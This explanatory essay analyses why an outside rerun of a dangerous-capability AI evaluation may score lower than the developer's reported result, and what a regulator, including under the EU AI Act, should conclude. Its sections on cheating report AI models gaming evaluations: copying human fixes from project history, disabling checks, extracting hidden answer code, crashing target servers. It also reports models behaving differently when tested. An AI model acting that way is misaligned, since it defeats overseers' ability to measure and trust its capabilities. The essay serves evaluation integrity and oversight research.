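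A small drop on one benchmark could be due to chance, but similar drops on several benchmarks are harder to explain that way. Suppose scores on five unrelated benchmarks each fall by 3 points, with a standard error of 2 points for each drop. No single drop is statistically significant, but the average drop has a standard error of only 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all five. If the provider's logs contain no errors and the scores stay low in a second harness, the most likely explanation is a different model or a lower reasoning setting.

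## Lower because the original result was too high

The original 60% may have been higher than the system's normal score if the outside body still gets 45% when it uses the developer's harness on the same kind of machines and a checksum confirms that it tested the same model.

A rerun with the developer's own harness reveals only some kinds of inflation. A scoring mistake in the harness will produce the same inflated 60%, and so will answers that the model memorised during training. The rerun comes out lower mainly if the developer published a lucky run, miscounted, or left open a loophole that somebody has since closed. To find the other kinds of inflation, the outside body has to check the scoring or write new tasks.

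### Honest and dishonest inflation

Most of the mechanisms work the same way whether or not anybody meant to mislead. A team whose first run crashed may repeat the test until a run looks healthy, and publish a lucky result in good faith. Another team may run the test twenty times so that it can publish the best result. Nobody can tell from the score what either team knew or intended. Only inventing or altering results is always dishonest. Reporting pass@10 isn't inflation if the developer labels it as pass@10.

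A developer can also report an inflated score without knowing it because of its evaluation software. Sun and colleagues report that some open-source frameworks always make option A the correct answer to GPQA Diamond questions. When they changed the order of the options or moved the correct answer, scores mostly shifted by more than 5 points, and most models did worse with the answer in a random position. Still, large inflation doesn't seem common on this benchmark, since the scores that developers reported mostly held up when Epoch AI checked them.

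### The best of several runs

Suppose the model's single-run scores on the 40 hacking tasks average 54.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and the developer publishes the highest of five runs. The highest falls below a given score only if all five runs do, which has probability F⁵ if each run does so with probability F. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of five is 1.16 standard deviations above the average, or 5.5 points here, so the developer will typically report about 60%.

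The outside body then makes a single run. Each of the six runs, the developer's five and this one, is equally likely to be the highest, so the rerun falls short of the published score five times out of six, ignoring ties. Every reported score is accurate, but the developer left out four runs. If the outside body doesn't know about those four and tests for a difference at the 5% level, it will find a significant drop about 9% of the time, instead of the 2.5% it should expect.

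The inflation from publishing the best of several runs grows slowly with the number of runs. The best score is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above the average for two runs, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The developer would need several hundred runs to inflate a single-run score by 15 points, or about twenty if every task had a success rate near 50%. Averaging removes most of the inflation. If the developer averaged 12 attempts per task, repeated that procedure five times and published the best average, the score would rise by only 1.6 points. Selection is therefore a good explanation for a 5-point gap between single runs, but a poor one for a 15-point gap between 12-attempt averages.

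The gain from publishing the best seed's score can be larger on short tests. In Sun and colleagues' 16-seed experiment, one model with 1.5 billion parameters scored between 18.3% and 36.7% on AIME 2024, averaging about 28.4%. Its best score would have overstated that average by about 8 points.

### Tuned prompts and memorised answers

Tuning a prompt on the test tasks can introduce a second kind of error besides luck. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts, runs each one once on the 40 tasks and keeps the winner. If all 20 are equally good, the winning score is about 8.8 points too high on average, and the excess disappears when that prompt is run again. But a prompt may also win because it suits these particular tasks, as the hint about weak passwords would. That advantage persists in every rerun on the same tasks but shrinks or disappears on new ones. It can arise without bad intent if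 an engineer reads each day's failures and adjusts the prompt to prevent them.

Contamination means that the model's training data includes test material, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method for reasoning models, notes that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory but fail on benchmarks released after their training data ends. Contamination can happen by accident because developers train on huge collections of web pages, but a developer could also add the test on purpose.

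Memorising a few answers can raise a model's score noticeably. If the model had a 10% chance of solving each of seven hard hacking tasks and then memorised their secret strings, its score on the 40 tasks would rise by about 16 points. But it would still have the strings memorised in September, so they would raise its score then as much as in June.

### Small reasoning models on AIME 2024

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated a group of small open-weight models. Its headline figure covers four models whose developers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

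| Model | Reported on AIME 2024 | Re-measured | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| II-Thought | 34.2% | 32.0% | 2.2 points |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 6.1 points |
| FastCuRL | 43.1% | 36.3% | 6.8 points |
| OpenRS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 17.0 points |

The researchers ran every model in one harness on rented machines with the same type of chip, and averaged ten runs with different seeds. They tuned the temperature and a related setting separately for each model, which makes weak elicitation a less likely reason for the drops. They also compared each model with its starting model, problem by problem. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL were still significantly better than their starting models on many benchmarks. The OpenRS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, showed no significant improvement.

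The study doesn't establish that the drops came from developers picking their best runs. It lists the original scores as averages of 16 to 64 answers per problem. It gives 32 for OpenRS3, but that may be wrong for the 46.7% in the table. A model that solves 14 of the 30 problems in a single run scores 46.7%, while an average of 32 runs would equal a whole number of problems only about one time in 32.

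How surprising the 17-point drop is depends on the number of runs behind the 46.7%. With 30 independent problems, the standard deviation of a single run can't exceed 9.1 points. If 46.7% was a 32-run average, the drop is more than five standard errors, and chance doesn't explain it. If it was a single run, the drop could be as little as 1.8 standard errors, and the developer could have reported one lucky run without hiding anything.

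The machines may also have contributed to the lower scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran another model with the same software on the same type of chip, it scored 7.3% on their own cluster and 11.3% on rented machines. A difference of that size could explain II-Thought's drop, but probably not OpenRS3's.

### Scorers that accept too much

An automatic scorer checks for something that usually accompanies a correct solution, such as passing software tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked software project maintainers to judge agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR doesn't conclude that the agents are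 incapable of better work, because the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their solutions after feedback.

The benchmark score is still correct as a count of solutions that pass the tests, but it is too high if presented as the share of problems the agent can fix to a professional standard. Anyone who reruns the benchmark with the same tests will get a similar score and repeat the mistake.

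### Models that cheat

Sometimes the model exploits the weakness in the scoring. Hamin and Edelman (CAISI, 2025) define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers built the task. Their types of cheating include solution contamination, where the agent finds the answer during the test, for instance on the internet, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scorer without doing the task.

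IQuest-Coder, a coding model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, from The Decoder, reports that the test environment contained each project's complete history, including changes made after the problem arose. The model found the human programmers' fixes there and copied them. A commenter on Hacker News assumed this was an honest oversight because the developer, IQuestLab, had published the transcripts. In another Hacker News thread, members of the SWE-bench team described this kind of leak as a bug in their own code that has since been patched. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that Epoch deletes the later history and blocks network access, so a rerun there should score lower even if both parties follow the benchmark's instructions in good faith.

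CAISI searched its old transcripts and found successful cheating in 0.3% of attempts on Cybench, about 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on its internal version of CVE-Bench. It treats these rates as lower bounds. On CVE-Bench, agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw, but some flooded the server with data until it crashed. ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that the benchmark's developers have since closed loopholes of this kind, which lowered agents' success rates.

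Averages over many models can hide a larger effect on one of them. In the examples that CAISI published, o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench tasks by disabling checks or writing code that worked only for the tests. This added 1 point to its score, and CAISI found no such cases for the other four models. Blocking a source of answers can lower scores far more. CAISI's *Background* cites work by the testing company Scale AI in which models' performance fell by about 15% after testers blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

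AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in the institute's hacking tests, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. Many attempts to cheat fail, so this rate doesn't mean that the score is 14 points too high. On Cybench, for example, CAISI saw every model try to guess secret strings, but none guessed right.

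### Scoring a cheated attempt

Two testers can agree on which attempts involved cheating and still report very different results. METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR measures the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

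| Treatment of cheated attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a developer's scorer accepted the cheated solutions and an outside body failed them, the same transcripts would give results more than 20 times apart. METR adds that prompt wording can affect how much a model cheats, so two testers may observe different amounts of cheating.

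In the running example, the developer recorded 288 successes in 480 attempts. Suppose the model cheated in 72 of the 288. The score is 60% if those count as successes and 45% if they count as failures. If the model had been unable to cheat, it might have solved some of those tasks properly, so its score without cheating lies between the two. Discarding the 72 attempts gives 53%, but this assumes that the model would have done as well in those attempts as in the rest. Models may well cheat more on tasks they find hard, in which case 53% is too high. Discarding cheated attempts caused a related problem for METR, which was left with no data for several of its long tasks.

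In a dangerous-capability evaluation, it is less obvious that an unintended solution should fail, because a real attacker who finds a password in a forgotten file has still broken in. CAISI argues that solutions should be judged by the evaluator's intent, since otherwise the test doesn't measure what its users think it does. In one of CAISI's own tests, agents found the secret string in a configuration file that the testers had left accessible by mistake and that no real target would contain. An unintended solution that would also work on a real server is evidence of danger, so it should be counted separately.

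### Telling the causes apart

Records of every run, new scoring of the stored transcripts, and results on new tasks can distinguish inflation from the other explanations. The table shows how each source of inflation should affect the score.

| Cause | Rerun with the same tasks and harness | Careful rescoring of the original transcripts | New tasks of equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several runs | lower | no change | lower |
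| Prompt tuned on the test tasks | lower only by the lucky part | no change | lower |
| Answers in the training data | no change | usually no change | lower |
| Scoring errors | no change | lower | lower if the scorer is corrected |
| Cheating | no change if the loophole is open | lower | lower if the loophole is closed |

To detect selection, the outside body needs the task-by-task results of every run, including unpublished ones. If the published score is the highest of 12 and the other 11 average 52%, a rerun score near 52% needs no further explanation. A developer could withhold the bad runs, so the outside body should check the logs against the run numbers or the record of model usage. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) favours publishing complete logs for each prompt and run, partly because most comparisons on AIME 2025 relied on a single pass through the problems.

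The logs also show which tasks account for the drop of 72 successes, from 288 to 216. If the model solved six tasks in all 12 attempts originally and in none of the 12 later, those six tasks explain the whole drop, and luck can't be the reason. A closed loophole or a change to the tasks is much more likely. If the model lost one or two successes on each of many tasks, it probably performed slightly worse throughout, which suggests the cause is the setup or the model.

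Rescoring 480 long transcripts by hand is slow. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a faster method. Several language models read each transcript together with a list of known tricks and the intended solution. Each reviewing model scores its confidence that the tested model cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports the cases with an average score of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but the reviewing models may have missed others.

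Shared transcripts can help long after a test. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the SWE-bench leaderboard stored transcripts, so outsiders could assess the effect of the project-history loophole after someone discovered it. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, which CAISI had allowed. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether to allow it.

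Fresh tasks are the best check for contamination and overtuned prompts, but they add chance error from the choice of tasks, which a rerun on the same tasks avoids. For the easy-and-hard mix, the difference between scores on two sets of 40 tasks would have a standard error of 8.7 points even with unlimited attempts, so a 15-point drop would be only 1.7 standard errors. The outside body would need about 105 tasks in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size.

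The new tasks must also be as hard as the original ones. One way to ensure this is to write all the tasks together and hold back a random half before anyone tests a model. If the original tasks already exist, the outside body can run a reference model that has seen neither set on both. If the reference model drops from 40% to 36%, the new tasks are probably somewhat harder, and about 11 of the 15 points remain unexplained. Hochlehnert and colleagues made a similar comparison with AIME 2025, which is harder than AIME 2024. They found that II-Thought's improvement over its starting model on the 2024 problems mostly did not carry over to the 2025 problems, and they interpret this as overfitting.

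### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of benchmarks

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro at first seems to show that DeepSeek's own results were too high. The model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, according to the results in DeepSeek's technical report. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The two estimates come from different sets of benchmarks, so this was not a rerun. CAISI did repeat DeepSeek's test on GPQA Diamond, and got the same result. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it on all five of CAISI's science and mathematics tests. It was 14 to 17 points behind on hacking, abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language.

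DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that suit V4 Pro and reported each score accurately. CAISI committed to its own set in advance, so it can't have picked tests because V4 Pro did badly on them, but its set may give more weight to the model's weak areas. Contamination is another possibility. CAISI describes PortBench and its ARC-AGI-2 tasks as held-out and uncontaminated, and V4 Pro did comparatively badly on both. However, the gap is nearly as wide on the hacking test, which CAISI built from challenges on an existing training platform and doesn't describe as held-out. CAISI's standard agent and token budget may also have suited V4 Pro less well than DeepSeek's own setup did.

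To show that DeepSeek's scores were inflated, CAISI would have to rerun more of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, or write new tasks that match them in subject and difficulty. If V4 Pro fell further behind Opus 4.6 on the new tasks than on the original benchmarks, that would be evidence of contamination or overtuning.

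## What a regulator should conclude and do

If a developer reports a score of 60% and an outside rerun gets 45%, a regulator has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards and whether the developer reported its test properly. It will often have to decide about safeguards before it knows why the scores differ, because tracing the cause can take weeks and the model may already be on the market.

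### Why a lower rerun proves less than a higher one

If a model breaks into a practice server even once, without cheating or hints about that server, it can do so. A failure shows only that the model didn't manage it with that harness, prompt and budget. A higher score in the rerun therefore suggests that the developer understated the risk, but a lower score doesn't show that a dangerous capability is absent.

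Even if the model had failed all 480 attempts in the rerun, that would prove fairly little. At the usual 95% confidence level, it would rule out an average success rate above about 0.6% in the outside body's setup. But an attacker with a 0.5% chance per attempt who can try 500 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and a better harness might raise the rate well above 0.5%. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before it took its present name in 2025, the AI Security Institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit nearly everything a well-motivated actor could. It also considered the science too immature for outside tests to certify a model as safe.

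If the threshold is a success rate of 50%, one success in 480 attempts shows that the model can do something dangerous but not that it has reached the threshold. A rerun's higher score can also be inflated in the same ways as an original score. The outside body may have counted attempts more generously, accepted solutions that involved cheating, or tuned its prompt on the test tasks. The AI Security Institute names the last of these as a way to overestimate a capability. The regulator should check its own work for these faults before it blames the developer.

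Once both scores have passed such checks, the regulator can base its decision about safeguards on the higher one. This biases the result slightly upward, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to have been raised by chance. For the easy-and-hard mix of tasks, the bias averages less than 3 points with one attempt per task and less than 1 point with 12, so it matters only if the score is very close to the threshold. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so both scores may still be too low.

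### Which side of the threshold each score is on

Suppose the developer must add stronger safeguards if the model solves at least 50% of the tasks.

| Original | Rerun | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Above | Above | Require the safeguards. The cause of any gap matters only for the developer's other claims or for a higher threshold. |
| Above | Below | Keep the safeguards and look for the cause. Relax them only if someone shows that the original was wrong. |
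| Below | Above | Check quickly that the extra successes are genuine. If they are, require the safeguards and ask how the developer tested. |
| Below | Below | Require nothing new on this evidence, but check whether a larger budget still raises the score. |

In the running example, the safeguards should stay. The developer might welcome the rerun's 45% if it meant avoiding the expense of the safeguards, but it isn't enough to point out that someone else got a lower score from the model. The developer should have to explain what was wrong with its own 60%, for instance by showing that the model had cheated in 72 of the 288 successful attempts behind that score.

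If the scores were reversed, with the developer reporting 45% and the outside body getting 60%, the rerun would have 72 more successes than the original, and testers could read a sample of its successful transcripts in a few days. If those successes were genuine, the regulator could act without first finding out why the developer's score was lower. The developer might have tested an earlier checkpoint or used a smaller token budget, but neither would make the current model less capable.

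Two scores below the threshold are less reassuring than they look, especially if both parties used the same harness, because a fault in the harness would lower both scores. A larger token budget could also raise the scores above the threshold. If each doubling of the budget still adds 4 points, a model at 45% will cross the threshold after two more doublings.

Scores very close to the threshold need more attempts per task. With 12 attempts, run-to-run variation gives the rerun's 45% a 90% interval of about 43% to 47%. That whole interval is below 50%, but it would include a threshold of 46%. Until more attempts settle such a case, it is safer to treat the score as above the threshold.

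### What the developer had to gain

Developers want high scores when they advertise a model and low ones when a threshold would oblige them to add safeguards. A hacking test can give a developer both motives at once, and which is stronger depends on where the score falls relative to the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a developer that reports 49% had an obvious reason to keep the score down. One that has already added the safeguards loses nothing by reporting 90% instead of 80%, and may gain customers. In the running example, inflating the score would have brought the developer an extra obligation, so deliberate inflation is fairly unlikely.

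A developer can easily understate a model's capability without writing anything false or faking a transcript. It can try fewer prompts, set a tighter budget and stop looking for improvements once the score seems low enough. When a reported score is just below a threshold, the regulator should ask for a record of all the settings the developer tried and run its own evaluation of the model with a larger budget.

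Motive is still only weak evidence about any particular score. Most kinds of inflation can happen by accident, and Epoch AI's comparison of eight companies was evidence against large average inflation. (That comparison used a science quiz that triggers no safeguards, so it says little about how developers behave near a threshold.)

A match also deserves less weight if the developer hired the outside body than if a government institute did the rerun. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluators whom developers choose and pay with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient.

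### Putting probabilities on the causes

A regulator can use Bayes' rule to update its initial suspicions with the results of later checks. For each possible cause, it multiplies the prior probability by the probability of the check's result if that cause were the true one. It then divides each product by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The numbers below are invented.

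| | Weaker elicitation | Different model | Inflated original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of passing the anchor test | 70% | 30% | 95% |
| Probability after the setup passes | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| Chance of a low score with the developer's harness | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Probability after a low score | 17% | 20% | 63% |

Weaker elicitation by the outside body starts at 60% because the developer knows its model best. The outside body's setup then passes an anchor test. A weak setup can easily pass a simple anchor, a different model would probably score lower on it, and an inflated original result on another test would have almost no effect on it. Multiplying each explanation's starting probability by the chance of a pass under that explanation gives 0.42 for weaker elicitation, 0.06 for a different model and 0.19 for an inflated original. Dividing each by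 their sum, 0.67, gives 63%, 9% and 28%.

So far, the probability of weaker elicitation has barely changed. If the setup had failed the anchor test, the result would have been much more informative, with probabilities of 55% for weaker elicitation, 42% for a different model and 3% for an inflated original.

The regulator then runs the developer's own harness, and the score stays low. This would be unlikely if the outside body's harness had been the problem, so the probability of weaker elicitation falls to 17% and the probability of an inflated original score rises to 63%. If the score had returned to about 60%, the probability of weaker elicitation would have risen to 88%.

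Different priors can lead to a different conclusion from the same two checks.

| Starting point | Priors (elicitation, model, inflation) | After both checks |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 60%, 20%, 20% | 17%, 20%, 63% |
| Outside body new to this kind of test | 80%, 10%, 10% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Outside body had only the public version | 45%, 45%, 10% | 15%, 50%, 35% |
| Developer had a strong reason to exaggerate | 35%, 15%, 50% | 6%, 8%, 86% |

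The likelihoods matter just as much, and the 80% for an inflated original is questionable. It fits a lucky run or a loophole that somebody has since closed, but memorised answers or a scoring error in the harness would produce 60% again. A regulator that considers those kinds of inflation more likely might lower the 80% to 30%, which would reduce the probability of an inflated original after both checks from 63% to 39%.

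The most useful next check is one whose result would differ depending on which remaining cause is correct. For example, if a checksum shows that both evaluations used the same model, the original calculation gives a 22% probability that the rerun used weaker elicitation and a 78% probability that the original result was inflated. That would justify demanding the records of every run the developer made, but not making a public accusation.

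### Swapping the harness and the model access

The three causes can combine, although the calculation treats them as alternatives. The outside body's harness may lower the model's score by a few points, and the filters on the public version may lower it by a few more. To separate these effects, the regulator has to change one thing at a time. In this invented example, each score comes from 12 attempts at each of the 40 tasks.

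| | Public version of the model | Version the developer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Outside body's harness | 45% | 49% |
| Developer's harness | 51% | 58% |

Changing only the harness adds 6 points, and changing only the model version adds 4. Changing both adds 13, so 3 of those points appear only when the two changes are made together. The final 58% matches the original 60% under a 10-point tolerance.

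A regulator that had tried only the developer's harness would have measured 51% and might have blamed the developer for the remaining 9 points. If it had changed the harness and the model version at the same time, it would have confirmed the original score without learning that part of the difference came from using the public version. This matters for judging safeguards, because a lower score on the public version may show that its filters are working.

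Each comparison is still subject to chance. For the easy-and-hard mix, the difference between any two of these scores has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the 4-point effect of the version is only about two standard errors. The extra 3 points have a standard error of 2.7 and could easily be noise. AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt in its own hacking tests. At that rate, the three additional runs would cost about $14,400.

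The regulator can do this only if it has access to both versions. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) asked the EU to guarantee access to models before and after the developer applies safety mitigations. The final regulation doesn't mention versions without mitigations, though access at the level of the provider's own employees would plausibly include them. The Commission should also record every request and response itself. If it makes the provider switch off its logging, nobody else will have a record of which version answered or which requests failed.

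### The order of the checks

By default, the regulator should start with the check that requires the fewest resources and stop when no further result could change its decision.

1. Recheck the arithmetic and the measure. Confirm that both scores use the same tasks, the same number of attempts and the same rule for crashed attempts. This takes hours and needs no access to the model.
2. Rescore the stored transcripts from both sides. *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes using transcripts in this way to check whether pass rates on hacking tasks hid problems that made them unrepresentative of real performance.
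3. Run the anchor tests, including one that uses tools.
4. Swap the harness and the model access, one at a time.
5. Hold a joint session in which the developer's engineers and the outside testers work on the same machines.
6. Test the model on fresh tasks. This is usually the most expensive step, because somebody has to write the tasks and establish how hard they are.

The order can change. If the developer's harness arrives on the first day and runs without trouble, the regulator should use it early, because in the Bayesian example it was far more informative than a passed anchor test. If the rerun scores higher than the original and crosses a threshold, the regulator should read the successful transcripts first. The AI Security Institute has described a similar approach to testing before release. It starts with automated tests that take a few days, then moves on to manual work and then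 to several weeks of expert testing if the earlier results are concerning or surprising.

A joint session can resolve misunderstandings that aren't covered in any document. If the developer's engineers can't get above 45% either, weak elicitation by the outside body is an unlikely explanation. The regulator should agree beforehand on what the engineers may change, and withhold some tasks from them. It should also consider the developer's incentives. Engineers who raise a score towards a threshold are acting against their employer's interest, so their success is more convincing than their failure.

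Outside testers have only recently had the option of working inside a developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases, neither of which was a rerun of a score. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. A joint session with those restrictions couldn't settle a disputed score, because the testers need to run the model themselves.

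Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer see the report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. A report on a joint session should follow the same rules and list results from any unplanned settings separately.

### Acting under the EU's procedure

In the EU, a developer's formal right to answer comes late in the process. The European Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings before fining it. Article 7 of the Commission's implementing regulation then gives the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing and submit evidence. The response can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission doesn't have to consider late submissions, but Article 13 lets it extend the deadline if the provider asks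 in time and gives good reasons.

Three weeks is enough to recount results and rescore a sample of transcripts. It may be too short for new experiments, particularly if the provider first has to rebuild the outside body's test environment. The regulator should therefore complete the quicker checks, and preferably the joint session, before it issues preliminary findings. Under Article 8, the provider can't see the Commission's file until then, so the Commission would have to share the disputed results another way, perhaps by describing them in a request for information.

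The file may also be less useful to the provider than it seems. The provider receives every document that the findings mention, but with confidential parts removed. Only lawyers and technical experts from outside the company can see the unredacted documents. The engineers who wrote the original harness might spot a mistake in the rerun within minutes, but they may never see the relevant lines of a transcript.

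If waiting is too dangerous, Article 5 allows the Commission to order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points at first sight to a breach of the Act. A high score isn't a breach in itself, so the Commission would have to connect it to one of the provider's duties, for example by showing that the provider's evaluation missed a capability that reasonable effort would have revealed.

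A rerun result that is genuinely higher and crosses a threshold could meet both conditions. A lower result on its own almost certainly couldn't, even if it exposed careless testing, because it gives no reason to think the model is more dangerous than the provider reported.

The Commission can order these measures only before it opens proceedings. Uuk called this limit arbitrary in his comments on the draft, since investigations can take a long time and new risks may appear during them, but the final text keeps it. With a higher rerun in hand, the Commission should therefore decide about interim measures before it opens proceedings. (The regulation also refers to measures and binding commitments under Article 93 of the Act, which may offer another route.)

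Under Article 6, the Commission can reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete or misleading information. A provider that hides unpublished runs to explain away a gap between the original result and the rerun could therefore still face a new investigation.

### What an inconclusive verdict supports

An inconclusive verdict justifies trying again to reproduce the result and leaving existing safeguards in place. It doesn't justify removing a safeguard, accusing the developer of exaggeration, or telling the public that the outside body confirmed the developer's score.

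It can also justify temporary safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the safeguards would cost €2 million and would prevent an expected €40 million of harm if the model is above the threshold. They are worth having if there is more than a 5% chance that it is. A penalty such as a fine needs much stronger evidence, because it may punish the developer for something it didn't do.

Some companies have already taken precautions based on inconclusive tests. According to the International AI Safety Report, several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

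Kalkar and colleagues propose that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid evaluation result, so that a developer can't influence the outcome by withholding information. This works only if that result has consequences for the developer. Suppose a developer reports a score of 45%, the threshold is 50%, and the regulator still accepts the 45% after an inconclusive rerun. The developer would then benefit from refusing to share its harness, or from making too few attempts for anyone to check its score. The regulator can remove that benefit by treating the model as above the threshold until the developer supplies the missing evidence.

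That would be unfair if the outside body had caused the uncertainty, for instance by running out of money after one attempt per task. The rerun report should therefore identify what was missing and who could have provided it. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator couldn't assess for lack of information.

### How institutions have handled disagreement so far

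As of December 2026, no regulator appeared to have published a dispute over a rerun of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The nearest case is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rated the model lower than DeepSeek's own results did. CAISI published both estimates, acknowledged that its setup probably lowered one of its scores, and didn't accuse DeepSeek of misreporting. This is a good example of how to publish a disagreement, but no safeguards depended on the result, and the published evaluation includes no response from DeepSeek.

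In the EU, discussion has focused on who should do the testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a workshop where 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Such scores could help a regulator decide how much weight to give a rerun, but two well-qualified evaluators can still get different results.

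The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November, invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. Its questions include how to resolve disputes over the scope of an assessment, and on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report. None of them covers what to do when the evaluator's score differs from the provider's.

Kalkar and colleagues go further, proposing that the company respond to the findings by correcting the problem or giving reasons for disputing them. The evaluator would then retest as much as the issue required. If they still disagreed on a technical point, a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work would review it, and any unresolved issue would stay visible in the record. A separate arbitration authority would make binding decisions about access to information.

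An uninvolved panel may be hard to assemble. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and closely connected to the leading AI companies. They also leave it to a standards body to define how evaluators should treat uncertainty, so for now a panel would have to choose its own tolerance with both scores already known.
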